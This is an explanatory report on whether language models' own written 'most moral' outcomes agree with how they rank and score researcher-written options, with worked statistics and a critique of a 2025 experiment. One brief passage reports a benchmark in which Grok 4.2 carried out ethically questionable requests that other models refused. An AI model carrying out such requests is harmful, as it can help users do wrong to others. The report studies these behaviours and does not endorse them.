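# Do language models' own statements of the most moral outcome match their rankings?

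## Three ways to ask a model what is most moral

Researchers study large language models' answers to moral questions to find out which values the models favour. They can ask a model to rank a list of outcomes, grade each one, choose between two, or write the most moral outcome itself without being given a list. Different methods can give different results. For example, the outcome a model writes may be quite unlike the one it ranks first.

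In a made-up case, a town's reservoir holds sixty days of water and forecasters expect no rain. One farm owns legal rights to a third of the water. Forty people, most of them elderly, live at the far end of a leaking pipe, and their taps barely run. The town council must decide how much water each user gets. A researcher writes five outcomes, each reflecting a different moral view. A model first ranks them and then scores them from 0 to 100. The ranks and scores below are also made up.

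| Outcome | Moral view | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff bring water first to infants, the sick and the people at the end of the pipe, and ask each what they need | Care | 1 | 90 |
| The council sends water wherever it prevents the most suffering, even if some households get almost none | Utilitarian | 2 | 84 |
| Councillors and the farm's owner cut their own use first, in public, and ask everyone else to follow | Virtue | 3 | 88 |
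| Every household gets the same ration, because the council promised equal treatment | Deontological | 4 | 80 |
| Holders of water rights keep their water and sell it at whatever price buyers accept | Libertarian | 5 | 55 |

Each row is an *authored option*, meaning an outcome or action that the researchers wrote, or had another model write, and then showed to the model under test. The rank column is a *forced ranking*, in which the model must order a fixed list of authored options from most to least moral, without ties or abstentions. The ranks show only the order. The gap between first and second could be much smaller than the gap between fourth and fifth, and all five outcomes could be poor. The outcome ranked first is the one the model placed highest among these five, which may not be the one it would consider most moral overall.

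*Scoring*, where the model gives each authored option a number or grade for how moral it is, provides some information about how far apart the options are. In the fictional table, four of the scores lie within ten points of each other, and the libertarian outcome's score is 25 points below the nearest of them. Scores can also tie, but the model doesn't have to spread them out, so it could give all five options a 90. Nobody has defined what a score of 84 means either, so two models could order the options identically while one gave every option ten points less. The scores in the table also imply a slightly different order from the ranks, since the virtue outcome scores above the utilitarian one.

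Now the researcher removes the list and asks for the most moral outcome. The model might write that the council should lease half of the farm's water for two months at a fair price, guarantee every household a drinking ration, repair the pipe, and send volunteers to anyone who cannot collect water. This is a *written answer*, an outcome or recommendation that the model composes in open text with no options given. It matches none of the five rows, but combines parts of several and adds a repair that the researcher never offered. It also softens the dilemma by assuming money and volunteers that the case did not mention. The answer doesn't show what the model would give up if the town could afford only one of these measures, or how far below its own outcome it would place the others.

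A written answer can't be compared directly with a ranking, so someone first has to turn the text into a *value profile*, a list of numbers showing how strongly a set of answers expresses each moral view or value. The fictional answer might score 80 for utilitarian, 70 for care, 45 for deontological, 40 for virtue and 20 for libertarian. In *The Morality of Probability*, O’Doherty, Weinrauch and colleagues (2025) gave six models all three tasks and had the models rate their own texts to produce such profiles. Their request for a written answer included the words "most moral", which is unusual, because other studies of written answers ask for advice or an opinion instead.

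A fourth format, common in this research, is the *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options the researchers wrote and may not give a neutral reply. A single pick carries little information, so researchers repeat the question. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) estimates how likely a model is to choose an action from how often it picks each option over many prompts. If the model picks the care outcome over the equal ration in 17 of 20 tries, researchers can estimate how strongly it favors that outcome. With enough pairs, they can fit a numerical scale, called a utility, to the whole set of picks. The wording and layout of each pair can also affect the picks. Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that biases in how earlier studies presented the options had confounded those studies' results. In the example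 above, the model may have made some of its 17 picks because the care outcome was listed first.

### The five moral frameworks

The labels in the table name *moral frameworks*, families of moral views that researchers use to sort outcomes. O'Doherty and colleagues chose these five frameworks, and the descriptions follow theirs.

- The utilitarian framework values an action by how far it increases happiness and reduces suffering for the greatest number of people. It descends from Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill.
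- The deontological framework, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, starts from duties and universal moral laws that reason can establish. A promise binds the council even when breaking it would help more people.
- In the virtue framework the focus is on good character and a flourishing, harmonious life in society. Aristotle and Confucius are its usual sources.
- The care framework gives weight to relationships, empathy and the particular needs of the people in a situation.
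- Self-ownership, private property and freedom from interference are central to the libertarian framework, which draws on John Locke's theory of natural rights.

These labels describe the outcomes only loosely. A utilitarian could well choose the care outcome in the drought, because infants and the sick suffer most from thirst. Deontology and virtue ethics are mainly theories about acts and character, so a "deontological outcome" is shorthand for an outcome that someone reaches by keeping to a duty. If a model ranks the care option first, we can safely conclude only that it favoured that text over the other four. Whether it favoured care as a framework depends on how well the researcher wrote the options and whether the result holds across many dilemmas.

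### Schwartz's ten values

Many studies use a list of values from psychology instead of moral theories. In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He identifies ten values and arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Two dimensions summarise the circle.

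The first dimension runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Self-enhancement includes power (status and control over people and resources) and achievement (personal success by social standards). Self-transcendence includes benevolence (concern for the welfare of people one is in frequent contact with) and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature). The second dimension sets openness to change against conservation. Openness to change includes self-direction (independent thought and action) and stimulation (novelty and challenge). Conservation includes security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion). Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure for oneself, shares elements of openness to change and self-enhancement.

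Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People differ much more in which values they put first than in which values conflict. For example, someone who pursues their own success tends to have less time for helping others, wherever they live. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) adds that almost any action bears on more than one value, and that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do.

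The five frameworks are theories of what is right, while Schwartz's values are things people want, including power and hedonism, which few would call moral ideals. Scoring high on benevolence in a Schwartz questionnaire and ranking care outcomes first may reflect related tendencies, but the two results are not interchangeable.

Schwartz's theory is the most widely used one for measuring the values of language models, according to *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to these models. Schwartz describes values as beliefs tied to emotion, but applying his theory to a model doesn't require assuming that the model has emotions. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state underlies them. "Preference" is used in the same way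 throughout this subject. Saying that a model prefers care outcomes means that it ranks them high with some regularity, and doesn't assume that it experiences wanting or caring.

### Measuring how far two orderings agree

The usual measure of agreement between two orderings of the same items is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). It runs from 1, for identical orders, through 0, for no relation, to −1, for exactly reversed orders. When there are no ties, the formula is

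ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The drought example supplies three orderings of the same five frameworks: the forced ranking, the order that the scores imply, and the order in the written answer's value profile.

| Framework | Forced ranking | Order by score | Order in written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 1 | 2 |
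| Utilitarian | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Virtue | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Deontological | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Libertarian | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Between the ranking and the scores, only the utilitarian and virtue outcomes swap places. Each moves by one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between the ranking and the written answer, four outcomes each move by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

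That 0.8 may overstate the agreement, because the framework in first place has changed, and a question about the *most* moral outcome asks only about first place. Spearman's measure gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom. High values are also more likely to occur by chance in short lists. Two random orderings of five items reach 0.8 or more one time in fifteen, so a single dilemma proves very little.

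When scores tie, each tied item gets the average of the positions they share, and researchers compute an ordinary correlation on those ranks because the short formula no longer holds. In O'Doherty and colleagues' results, a *negative* ρ indicates agreement, because they correlate the rank numbers directly with the scores, and the best rank is a low number while the best score is a high one.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

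"The model contradicts itself" can describe at least three different findings, and they have different explanations.

When researchers compare a ranking with scores, the model has judged the same authored options twice. Only the form of the reply changes between the two, so if the virtue outcome in the five drought texts comes third in the ranking and second by score, the content of the options cannot be the cause. O'Doherty and colleagues' correlation comes from this kind of comparison, so even a strong correlation is not evidence that written answers match rankings.

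A written answer and a ranking differ much more, because the model composes an outcome for one and judges listed outcomes for the other. The outcome it composes may not be on the list. In the drought case, a model could write its lease-and-repair plan and then rank the care outcome first without being inconsistent, since the plan was not among the five. The two results can be compared only after someone has reduced the plan to a value profile, and an error at that step looks the same as a real disagreement between the model's answer and its ranking.

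A researcher can also compare a model's *stated value priority* with its choice in a specific case. The researcher first asks in the abstract which of two values matters more, such as equal treatment or help for the vulnerable, and later presents a situation in which they conflict. A model might name equal treatment and then choose to serve the sick first. This may be a contradiction, but it may also be sensible, since people often make exceptions to a general priority when the facts of a case strongly favor the other value.

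Some published findings compare methods that differ in more than one respect. Ye and colleagues report that the values a model shows in questionnaires often differ from those in its open-ended replies. However, a questionnaire usually asks about values in general terms and supplies the possible answers, while an open conversation deals with concrete situations and supplies no answers. The mismatch could come from either difference or from both.

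### Why the match matters

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* starts from the observation that people increasingly rely on models to make moral decisions or advise on them. Most people do this by describing a situation, such as a quarrel with a sibling or a decision about a parent's care, and reading the model's written answer, rather than by giving it five numbered outcomes to rank.

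Tests of model values often do something close to that. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one test the model's verdicts on cases, and 66 use cases that stay the same during testing. The model may give its verdict as right or wrong, a rating on a scale, a choice from a list, or free text. Formats with fixed replies are attractive because a program can tally thousands of them without anyone having to interpret a paragraph.

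The survey also found that nearly all the papers present cases in which the researchers have already picked out the morally relevant features. A list of authored options also fixes the possible solutions in advance. Someone who asks for advice about the drought supplies neither, and the most useful part of the reply might be pointing out the leaking pipe. If rankings reliably predicted written answers, a simple test with fixed options would be a fair guide to the advice people get. Otherwise, a model could pass the test and still give advice that favors different outcomes.

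Rankings also matter because developers use models to grade the output of other models, and a model acting on someone's behalf may have to choose from a few available actions. In these settings, the model's ranking or choice takes effect, and the model isn't asked to write a plan of its own.

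## The experiment that compared rankings, scores and self-written answers

In September 2025, O'Doherty and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia released a working paper on how six language models judge moral dilemmas. It appears to report the only published experiment in which the same models ranked prewritten options, scored them and wrote the outcome they considered "most moral". The team wanted to know what an AI system would optimise for if people gave it the authority to make decisions. They concluded from the rankings and scores that the models favour care and virtue. However, the outcomes that the models wrote themselves fitted the utilitarian framework best, and virtue came fourth out of five frameworks.

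### How the experiment worked

The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was not among the six under test, write 18 dilemmas, three on each of these themes: economics and resource allocation, climate and environment, health and wellbeing, geopolitics and national security, social justice, and technology and AI. There were 54 scenarios in total because each dilemma had a short version of 15 to 25 words, a medium one of 70 to 90 and a long one of 300 to 340. The team varied the length to test whether extra context changes a model's preferences.

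Each dilemma had five outcomes, one for each moral framework. The team says Claude drafted the dilemmas but writes only "we created" about the outcomes, so it isn't clear whether Claude drafted those too.

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini from OpenAI, Phi-4 from Microsoft, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, while the other four answer directly.

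For each scenario, each model ranked the five outcomes from most to least moral and gave each one a score from 0 to 100. Every model did both tasks ten times, which produced 3,240 sets of five ranks and five scores.

Separately, the models wrote their own "most moral" outcome for each scenario. They then rated how closely each answer conformed to each of the five frameworks, again from 0 to 100, with a sixth category, "Other", for anything the five did not cover. The averages of these ratings form a value profile.

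Both sets of numbers run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things. A score of 88 for a care outcome means the model rated that outcome as very moral. A rating of 72 for care on a written answer means the model rated the text as fairly close to care ethics, and the same text could rate just as high for two or three other frameworks. Subtracting one number from the other would therefore be meaningless, but the order of the frameworks can be compared across the two sets.

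O'Doherty and colleagues don't include the dilemmas, outcomes, prompts or written answers in their paper, which makes the written answers hard to check. They also don't state how many answers the models wrote (one per model per scenario would make 324), or whether each model rated only its own answers or every model's. They give a single value profile for all six models together, so readers can't tell whether, for example, GPT-4o's written answers matched its own scores.

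### What the models scored highest

The table gives the average score of the authored options for each framework.

| Model | Care | Virtue | Utilitarian | Deontological | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.1 | 87.6 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 61.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 57.1 |
| o3-mini | 88.9 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 60.3 |
| Phi-4 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 87.2 | 80.9 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 80.8 | 64.8 |
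| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.7 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 55.7 |
| All six | 88.6 | 87.7 | 85.5 | 81.5 | 61.0 |

The paper's breakdown by model leaves out GPT-4.1, so its row above is calculated from the six-model averages and the other five models' figures. The row matches the overall average of 82.6 and the 34.5-point range that the paper gives for GPT-4.1 elsewhere, so it is very likely right.

The clearest result is that every model scored libertarian outcomes lowest, at least 14 points below the next framework. Libertarian outcomes did worst on economics, where their average fell by 15%, and better than usual on geopolitics and social justice.

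The other four frameworks are much closer together. Only 3.1 points separate care from utilitarian in the six-model average. In GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, virtue and utilitarian outcomes are less than a point apart. Much of the average gap between those two comes from o3-mini, which scored utilitarian outcomes more than five points lower than any other model did. Phi-4 gave utilitarian outcomes its highest score, so the abstract's claim that care and virtue came out on top "across all models" is too strong.

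The rankings were broadly similar. On average, the two reasoning models ranked care outcomes at about 1.7, virtue outcomes at 2.0 and libertarian outcomes at 4.9. The other four models also ranked libertarian outcomes last, but ranked care outcomes at 2.7 on average. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 put the utilitarian outcome first more often than the care outcome, although they gave care the higher average score. For those three models, the rankings may be closer to the written answers than the scores are. However, the paper gives only approximate averages for the ranks, so a numerical comparison with the written answers has to use the scores.

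### What the models wrote

Here are the scores for authored options beside the value profile of the written answers.

| Framework | Average score of authored options | Place | Average fit of written answers | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 88.6 | 1 | 72.5 | 2 |
| Virtue | 87.7 | 2 | 60.5 | 4 |
| Utilitarian | 85.5 | 3 | 77.0 | 1 |
| Deontological | 81.5 | 4 | 61.8 | 3 |
| Libertarian | 61.0 | 5 | 39.4 | 5 |

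The "Other" category averaged only 13.9, which O'Doherty and colleagues take as a sign that the five frameworks covered the answers well. The averages for those five frameworks add up to 311, so a typical answer must have rated fairly high on several of them at once.

The text ranks care second and virtue third among the written answers, but in the table virtue is fourth, with 60.5, behind deontological with 61.8. The table is the better guide because it gives the actual numbers and the text has at least one other mistake of this kind. The text gives the reasoning models' average score for care outcomes as 91.4, which is higher than either reasoning model's average in the table (88.9 and 87.7).

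Virtue and deontological are only 1.3 points apart, and the ratings for each have a standard deviation of about 8.5, so a few different answers could have swapped them. Virtue's distance from first place is harder to dismiss. By score, virtue outcomes beat utilitarian ones by about two points, but in the written answers they trail by more than 16. The usual summary, that care lost first place to utilitarian, leaves out this larger change.

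### How far the two orders agree

O'Doherty and colleagues do not correlate the two orders. The calculations below are this report's own and use only the averages and percentages in the paper's tables.

Care and deontological each move by one place between the two lists, and virtue and utilitarian each move by two. The squared differences add up to 10, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. This apparently moderate agreement is weak evidence that the lists are related, because 27 of the 120 possible ways to order five items would agree at least this well. Two unrelated orders would therefore do so more than a fifth of the time.

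The agreement also depends entirely on the libertarian framework, which is last in both lists. Without it, the squared differences still add up to 10, but ρ is exactly 0. The scores therefore predict that the models will avoid writing libertarian answers, but not the order of the other four frameworks. With so few items, one near-tie can also change the result a lot. If virtue really came third, as in the order given in the paper's text, ρ would be 0.7 with the libertarian framework and 0.4 without it.

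The mismatch appears across all six themes. The paper gives the percentage by which each framework's average rises or falls in each theme, which is enough to work out the order within each one. Utilitarian outcomes come third by score in every theme. In the written answers, they come first in five themes and tie with care on social justice.

Agreement is worst on geopolitics and national security, where ρ is only 0.1. Deontological outcomes got their lowest scores there, about 75. The written answers on the same dilemmas were more deontological than average, at about 68, which put the deontological framework ahead of care. Perhaps the models brought up treaties and international law when they wrote about conflicts between states, but that is a guess. Each theme has only three dilemmas.

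The length of the scenario makes a surprising difference.

| Version | Order by score of authored options | Order in written answers | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Virtue, care, utilitarian, deontological, libertarian | Utilitarian, care, deontological, virtue, libertarian | 0.3 |
| Medium | Care, virtue, utilitarian, deontological, libertarian | Utilitarian, care, deontological, virtue, libertarian | 0.5 |
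| Long | Utilitarian, care, virtue, deontological, libertarian | Utilitarian, care, deontological, virtue, libertarian | 0.9 |

On the long versions, the two orders are the same except that virtue and deontological outcomes swap places. The order in the written answers is the same at every length, so the change comes from the scores. Scores for virtue outcomes fall from about 90 on the short versions to about 86 on the long ones, while scores for utilitarian outcomes rise from 84 to 87.

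This close match supports only weak conclusions, because the top three scores on the long versions lie within 1.3 points of each other. Phi-4 also has a large influence on these scores, since its scores for care outcomes drop by almost 11% on long versions. Without Phi-4, care would stay first with 88.4, followed by utilitarian with 86.8 and virtue with 86.1.

Still, the utilitarian figure rises even without Phi-4, and the pattern would be worth testing in a larger study. People who ask a model for advice often give more than 25 words of background. If scores and written answers converge when the model is given more detail about a case, tests with very short dilemmas would overstate the mismatch that users encounter.

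### Why the order may have changed

O'Doherty and colleagues don't explain the different order in the paper. They introduce it with the word "interestingly" and don't return to it in the discussion or conclusion. In the abstract they list with Microsoft Research, they mention only the preference for care and virtue.

In the discussion, the team argues that training on human feedback has strengthened compassion and character-driven values in models, which could explain why those two frameworks scored well. In this training, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people like. But if training made models value character so much, it is odd that virtue came fourth when they were free to write anything.

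Part of the explanation may be that the scores were so close. Suppose the care and utilitarian outcomes had tied in 15 of the 18 dilemmas, but in the other three the utilitarian outcome happened to be unattractive and the models scored it about 18 points lower. Those three dilemmas alone would produce the whole gap between the two frameworks. The paper doesn't include the outcomes, so readers can't check whether something like this happened.

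A second possibility is that the authored options separate the moral frameworks, while a model's written answer can combine them, as the lease-and-repair plan did in the drought case. In that case, a model may score the utilitarian option below the care option because some households get almost no water. The model's own plan avoids that sacrifice but still does a lot of good for many people, so it would probably get a high utilitarian rating.

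The word "outcome" may also matter, since it suits utilitarianism better than a theory about character. A model asked to write an outcome will probably describe who gets what and who benefits, and may have no reason to mention anyone's character. The authored virtue outcomes, by contrast, were included to represent virtue. If this is right, almost any sensible answer to the question would look more utilitarian than virtuous, whoever wrote it.

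The models could test these last two ideas fairly simply by rating the authored options for framework fit, as they did the written answers. If the care options also rated high as utilitarian, much of the reversal would disappear. Another useful check would be to have people write answers to the same dilemmas and have the models rate those the same way. O'Doherty and colleagues don't report doing either check.

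Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare models with people in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, but ask a different question. They showed models a dilemma with two options and asked for a compromise between them and, separately, for an alternative that changes the conflict itself, for example by bringing in someone the original options ignored. Graduate-level annotators did the same task. They did not ask for the "most moral" outcome, and the models and annotators saw two already written options before writing their own.

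Three philosophy specialists then designed checklists for three moral theories and used them to judge a sample of the alternatives. For instance, one deontological item is whether the alternative avoids carelessly sacrificing someone's basic rights for a greater benefit, and one utilitarian item is whether it produces the greatest utility in the long run. The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were as follows.

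| Who wrote the alternatives | Deontological | Utilitarian | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.9 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 85.0 | 89.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88.5 | 80.9 | 83.2 |

The three models' answers scored highest on the deontological checklist and lowest on the utilitarian one, nearly the opposite of the 2025 profile. But the people's alternatives also scored highest on the deontological checklist, which suggests that this checklist may just be easier to satisfy. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the theories, because each theory has its own list of questions.

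The same problem could affect the utilitarian rating of 77.0 in the earlier experiment. Without ratings of human answers or of the authored options, there is no way to know whether 77.0 is high for a utilitarian rating or 60.5 is low for a virtue rating.

### Eighteen dilemmas and six older models

The 32,400 ranks and scores all come from the same 18 stories, so the experiment is smaller than it sounds. Using ten runs and three lengths helps measure how much a model varies, but it doesn't add new stories. Each story also had just one outcome per framework, which makes it hard to separate a model's opinion of virtue, for example, from its opinion of how the virtue outcome was written. If Claude drafted all the outcomes, any habit in its writing could have affected every dilemma. A better design would have several authors write several versions of each outcome.

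O'Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas simplify real decisions and that Claude may have given them a Western slant. They expected the written answers to help with the slant, since the Chinese models could respond however they liked. But they don't report the written answers separately for Chinese and American models, so readers can't tell whether this helped.

All six models are also out of date. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026, though a few newer studies address related questions.

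*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave a yes-or-no style verdict and then named the ethical framework behind it, from utilitarian, deontological, virtue, care, contractualist (roughly, based on rules that people could agree to) and "other". For every model, utilitarian and deontological together made up at least three quarters of the labels. Gemini 3 Flash chose utilitarian about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose deontological for 41 to 45% of its answers.

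Care and virtue, the two highest-scoring frameworks in the 2025 experiment, were therefore minority labels here. This weakly supports the idea that a model can rate care and virtue outcomes highly when it sees them and still describe its own judgments in other terms. The support is weak partly because a model could name only one framework per verdict, so an answer that was 80% utilitarian and 75% care would count only as utilitarian. Madur also included 15 trolley problems, in which saving more people usually means breaking a rule against harming someone, so "utilitarian" and "deontological" were the obvious labels for them.

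The framework labels were also less stable than the verdicts. When Madur switched on the models' reasoning mode, the usual verdict changed in 1 to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the usual framework label changed in 9 to 19%. A model can evidently keep its verdict but label it with a different moral framework.

Newer models also seem to differ from each other more than the six older ones did. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark that tests whether models carry out ethically questionable requests. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses by majority vote, so at least two of the judges were also being tested. Anthropic's Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was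 the most consequentialist, meaning it gave the most weight to results, and it carried out requests that other models refused.

Deciding whether to help a user is very different from writing the most moral outcome of a dilemma, so we can't infer from these results what Claude or Grok would write. But the results do make an average across several models less useful. If one model wrote strongly deontological answers and another wrote strongly utilitarian ones, averaging them could produce two moderate ratings that describe neither model. Anyone replicating the experiment would need to publish each model's value profile next to its ranking and scores.

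## Why rankings and scores of the same options can disagree

In O'Doherty and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1 ranked utilitarian outcomes first more often than any others, but they came fourth of five by average score. Comparing GPT-4.1's ranking with written answers therefore depends on which measure is used. GPT-4.1's view of the authored options agrees with the utilitarian lean of the six models' written answers when judged by first places, but looks like a sharp reversal when judged by average score.

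The disagreement is milder with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Care came first less often than utilitarian but scored higher, by 2.7 points with GPT-4o and 1.9 points with DeepSeek-V3.

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The team used Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), to measure how well each model's ten rankings agreed with one another. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.97, the highest of the six models, and its scores were about as stable.

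### Most first places, lower average

A made-up example with two options, U and C, shows how this can happen without any contradiction.

| Dilemmas | Score of U | Score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 92 | 90 | U |
| Four | 70 | 90 | C |
| Average of all ten | 83.2 | 90 | |

U's average is (6 × 92 + 4 × 70) / 10 = 83.2. The ranks and scores agree in every dilemma, but U ranks first in six of the ten while C has the higher average score. Counting first places measures how often an option wins but not by how much, so in that count six narrow wins outweigh four heavy losses.

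GPT-4.1's utilitarian outcomes scored 5.7 points below its care outcomes on average. If they scored two points above care in 60% of the dilemmas, they would have to score about 17 points below it in the rest, which is a large gap. But with five options, an outcome can rank first most often without ranking first in a majority of dilemmas. Care and virtue had the same average, so they may have split first places between them. Suppose utilitarian outcomes ranked first in seven of the 18 dilemmas, care and virtue in five each, and deontological in one. If utilitarian outcomes again led care by two points in their seven, they would only need to trail it by about 11 points in the other 11 to produce the same average difference.

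The two results measure different things, so neither is the "real" ranking. First places are the better guide to which framework's outcome GPT-4.1 most often considers most moral. The average also reflects how poorly an outcome does in the dilemmas where it loses.

### Conflict within one dilemma

Averaging can't explain a case in which a model ranks U above C and then, in the same dilemma, scores C at 92 and U at 88. Finding such cases requires checking every pair of outcomes. Five outcomes make ten pairs, so ten runs over 54 scenarios give 5,400 pairs per model. O'Doherty and colleagues don't report for how many of these pairs the ranking and scores disagree.

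A rank correlation of −1 between a model's ranks and its scores would mean perfect agreement. The reported correlations were −0.78 for o3-mini, −0.77 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.75 for GPT-4.1, −0.70 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and −0.64 for Phi-4.

These figures may understate the agreement between rankings and scores, because the team appears to have pooled all the scenarios for each model. Ranks restart at 1 in every scenario, but scores can be generally higher in one scenario than in another. Suppose a model scores the outcomes in one dilemma 95, 94, 93, 92 and 91, scores those in another 85, 84, 83, 82 and 81, and ranks both sets in exactly that order. Its rankings and scores never conflict, but the pooled correlation is only −0.49. In the experiment, short scenarios did get higher scores overall. A correlation of −0.75 could therefore reflect many conflicts or very few.

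*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models' scores conflict with their pairwise comparisons. The models judged the quality of other models' answers rather than the morality of outcomes, but the formats are the same. Each model scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. A pair counted as a conflict if the answer with the higher score lost or tied the comparison, or if the comparison favored one of two answers with equal scores. By this definition, scores and comparisons conflicted in 28% of pairs for GPT-4o, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

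Those percentages include ties as well as reversals. On a five-point scale, two good answers will often both get a 4, and naming one as better doesn't really contradict those scores. Wang and colleagues tested whether the coarse scale caused the conflicts by using a 100-point scale and replacing the single score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Conflicts fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B but only to 23% for GPT-4o, so the coarse scale explains just part of the problem.

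A scale from 0 to 100 can also be coarse in practice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on such a scale. On the same 7,000 pairs of answers, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score 59.8% of the time, but declared a tie 3.9% of the time when it compared them directly.

Landesberg used reference scores to check whether the extra winners from direct comparisons were real or arbitrary. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score although the reference favoured one. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it nearly always named a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. It could evidently tell many of the answers apart even though it had scored them equally.

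Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about comparisons. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged 29 pairs of answers deliberately close in quality. Their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the models still picked winners, and on some questions the winner kept changing between identical runs.

The two findings fit together fairly well. Some of Landesberg's pairs differed greatly in quality, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94% on those to 66% on the closest pairs. Making a model choose seems to reveal a difference when there is one and to produce a more or less arbitrary winner otherwise. The benefit of comparing may also depend on the task. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that when models reviewed academic papers, the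 advantage of comparisons came from where the ratings fell on the scale, not from a better ordering.

Moral dilemmas have no reference scores, so nobody can calculate an equivalent of the 78.5% for them. Ties could still matter a great deal for GPT-4.1. If it gave the care and utilitarian outcomes 90 each in some scenarios, the forced ranking would have made it put one above the other. If it usually put the utilitarian outcome above the care outcome in these ties, the utilitarian outcome would rank first more often without having a higher average score.

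### Turning choices between pairs into a ranking

Many studies collect forced choices between two options and calculate a ranking from them, rather than asking the model for a ranking. This calculation requires further assumptions.

Suppose a model compares three of the drought outcomes, 30 times for each pair. Care beats utilitarian 20 times, utilitarian beats libertarian 20 times, and care beats libertarian 24 times.

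The simplest summary is an option's *win rate*, the share of its comparisons that it wins. The care outcome wins 44 of 60 (73%), the utilitarian outcome 30 of 60 (50%) and the libertarian outcome 16 of 60 (27%). Win rates are misleading when the options are compared with different alternatives. If the researcher had compared the utilitarian outcome only with the libertarian one, its win rate would have been 67%.

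The *Bradley-Terry model* corrects for this by giving each option a strength, s. The probability that option i beats option j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most likely. In this example, strengths of 4 for care, 2 for utilitarian and 1 for libertarian fit exactly. They predict that care beats utilitarian 4/6 of the time (20 of 30), care beats libertarian 4/5 of the time (24 of 30) and utilitarian beats libertarian 2/3 of the time (20 of 30). Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. The model can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If care and libertarian had not been compared, it would still predict 24 wins out of 30 for care, based on the other two pairs.

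Social scientists also use comparisons between texts to place them on a scale, such as how negative a political advertisement is. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that scores calculated from human annotators' comparisons are more reliable than experts' direct ratings.

*Elo ratings*, which come from chess, use a formula equivalent to Bradley-Terry but update after every comparison. If two options start at 1500 and the maximum change is 32 points, the winner moves to 1516 and the loser to 1484. Beating a stronger opponent earns more points than beating a weaker one, so the same choices can produce different final ratings if they are processed in a different order. This makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline over time, but not for written outcomes, which stay the same. Researchers can average the ratings over many shuffled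 orders, or fit Bradley-Terry to all the choices at once.

A *Thurstonian model* allows some options to be harder to judge than others. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted one to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes. They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, not which was more moral. In their version, the value of each outcome varies from one comparison to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

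P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

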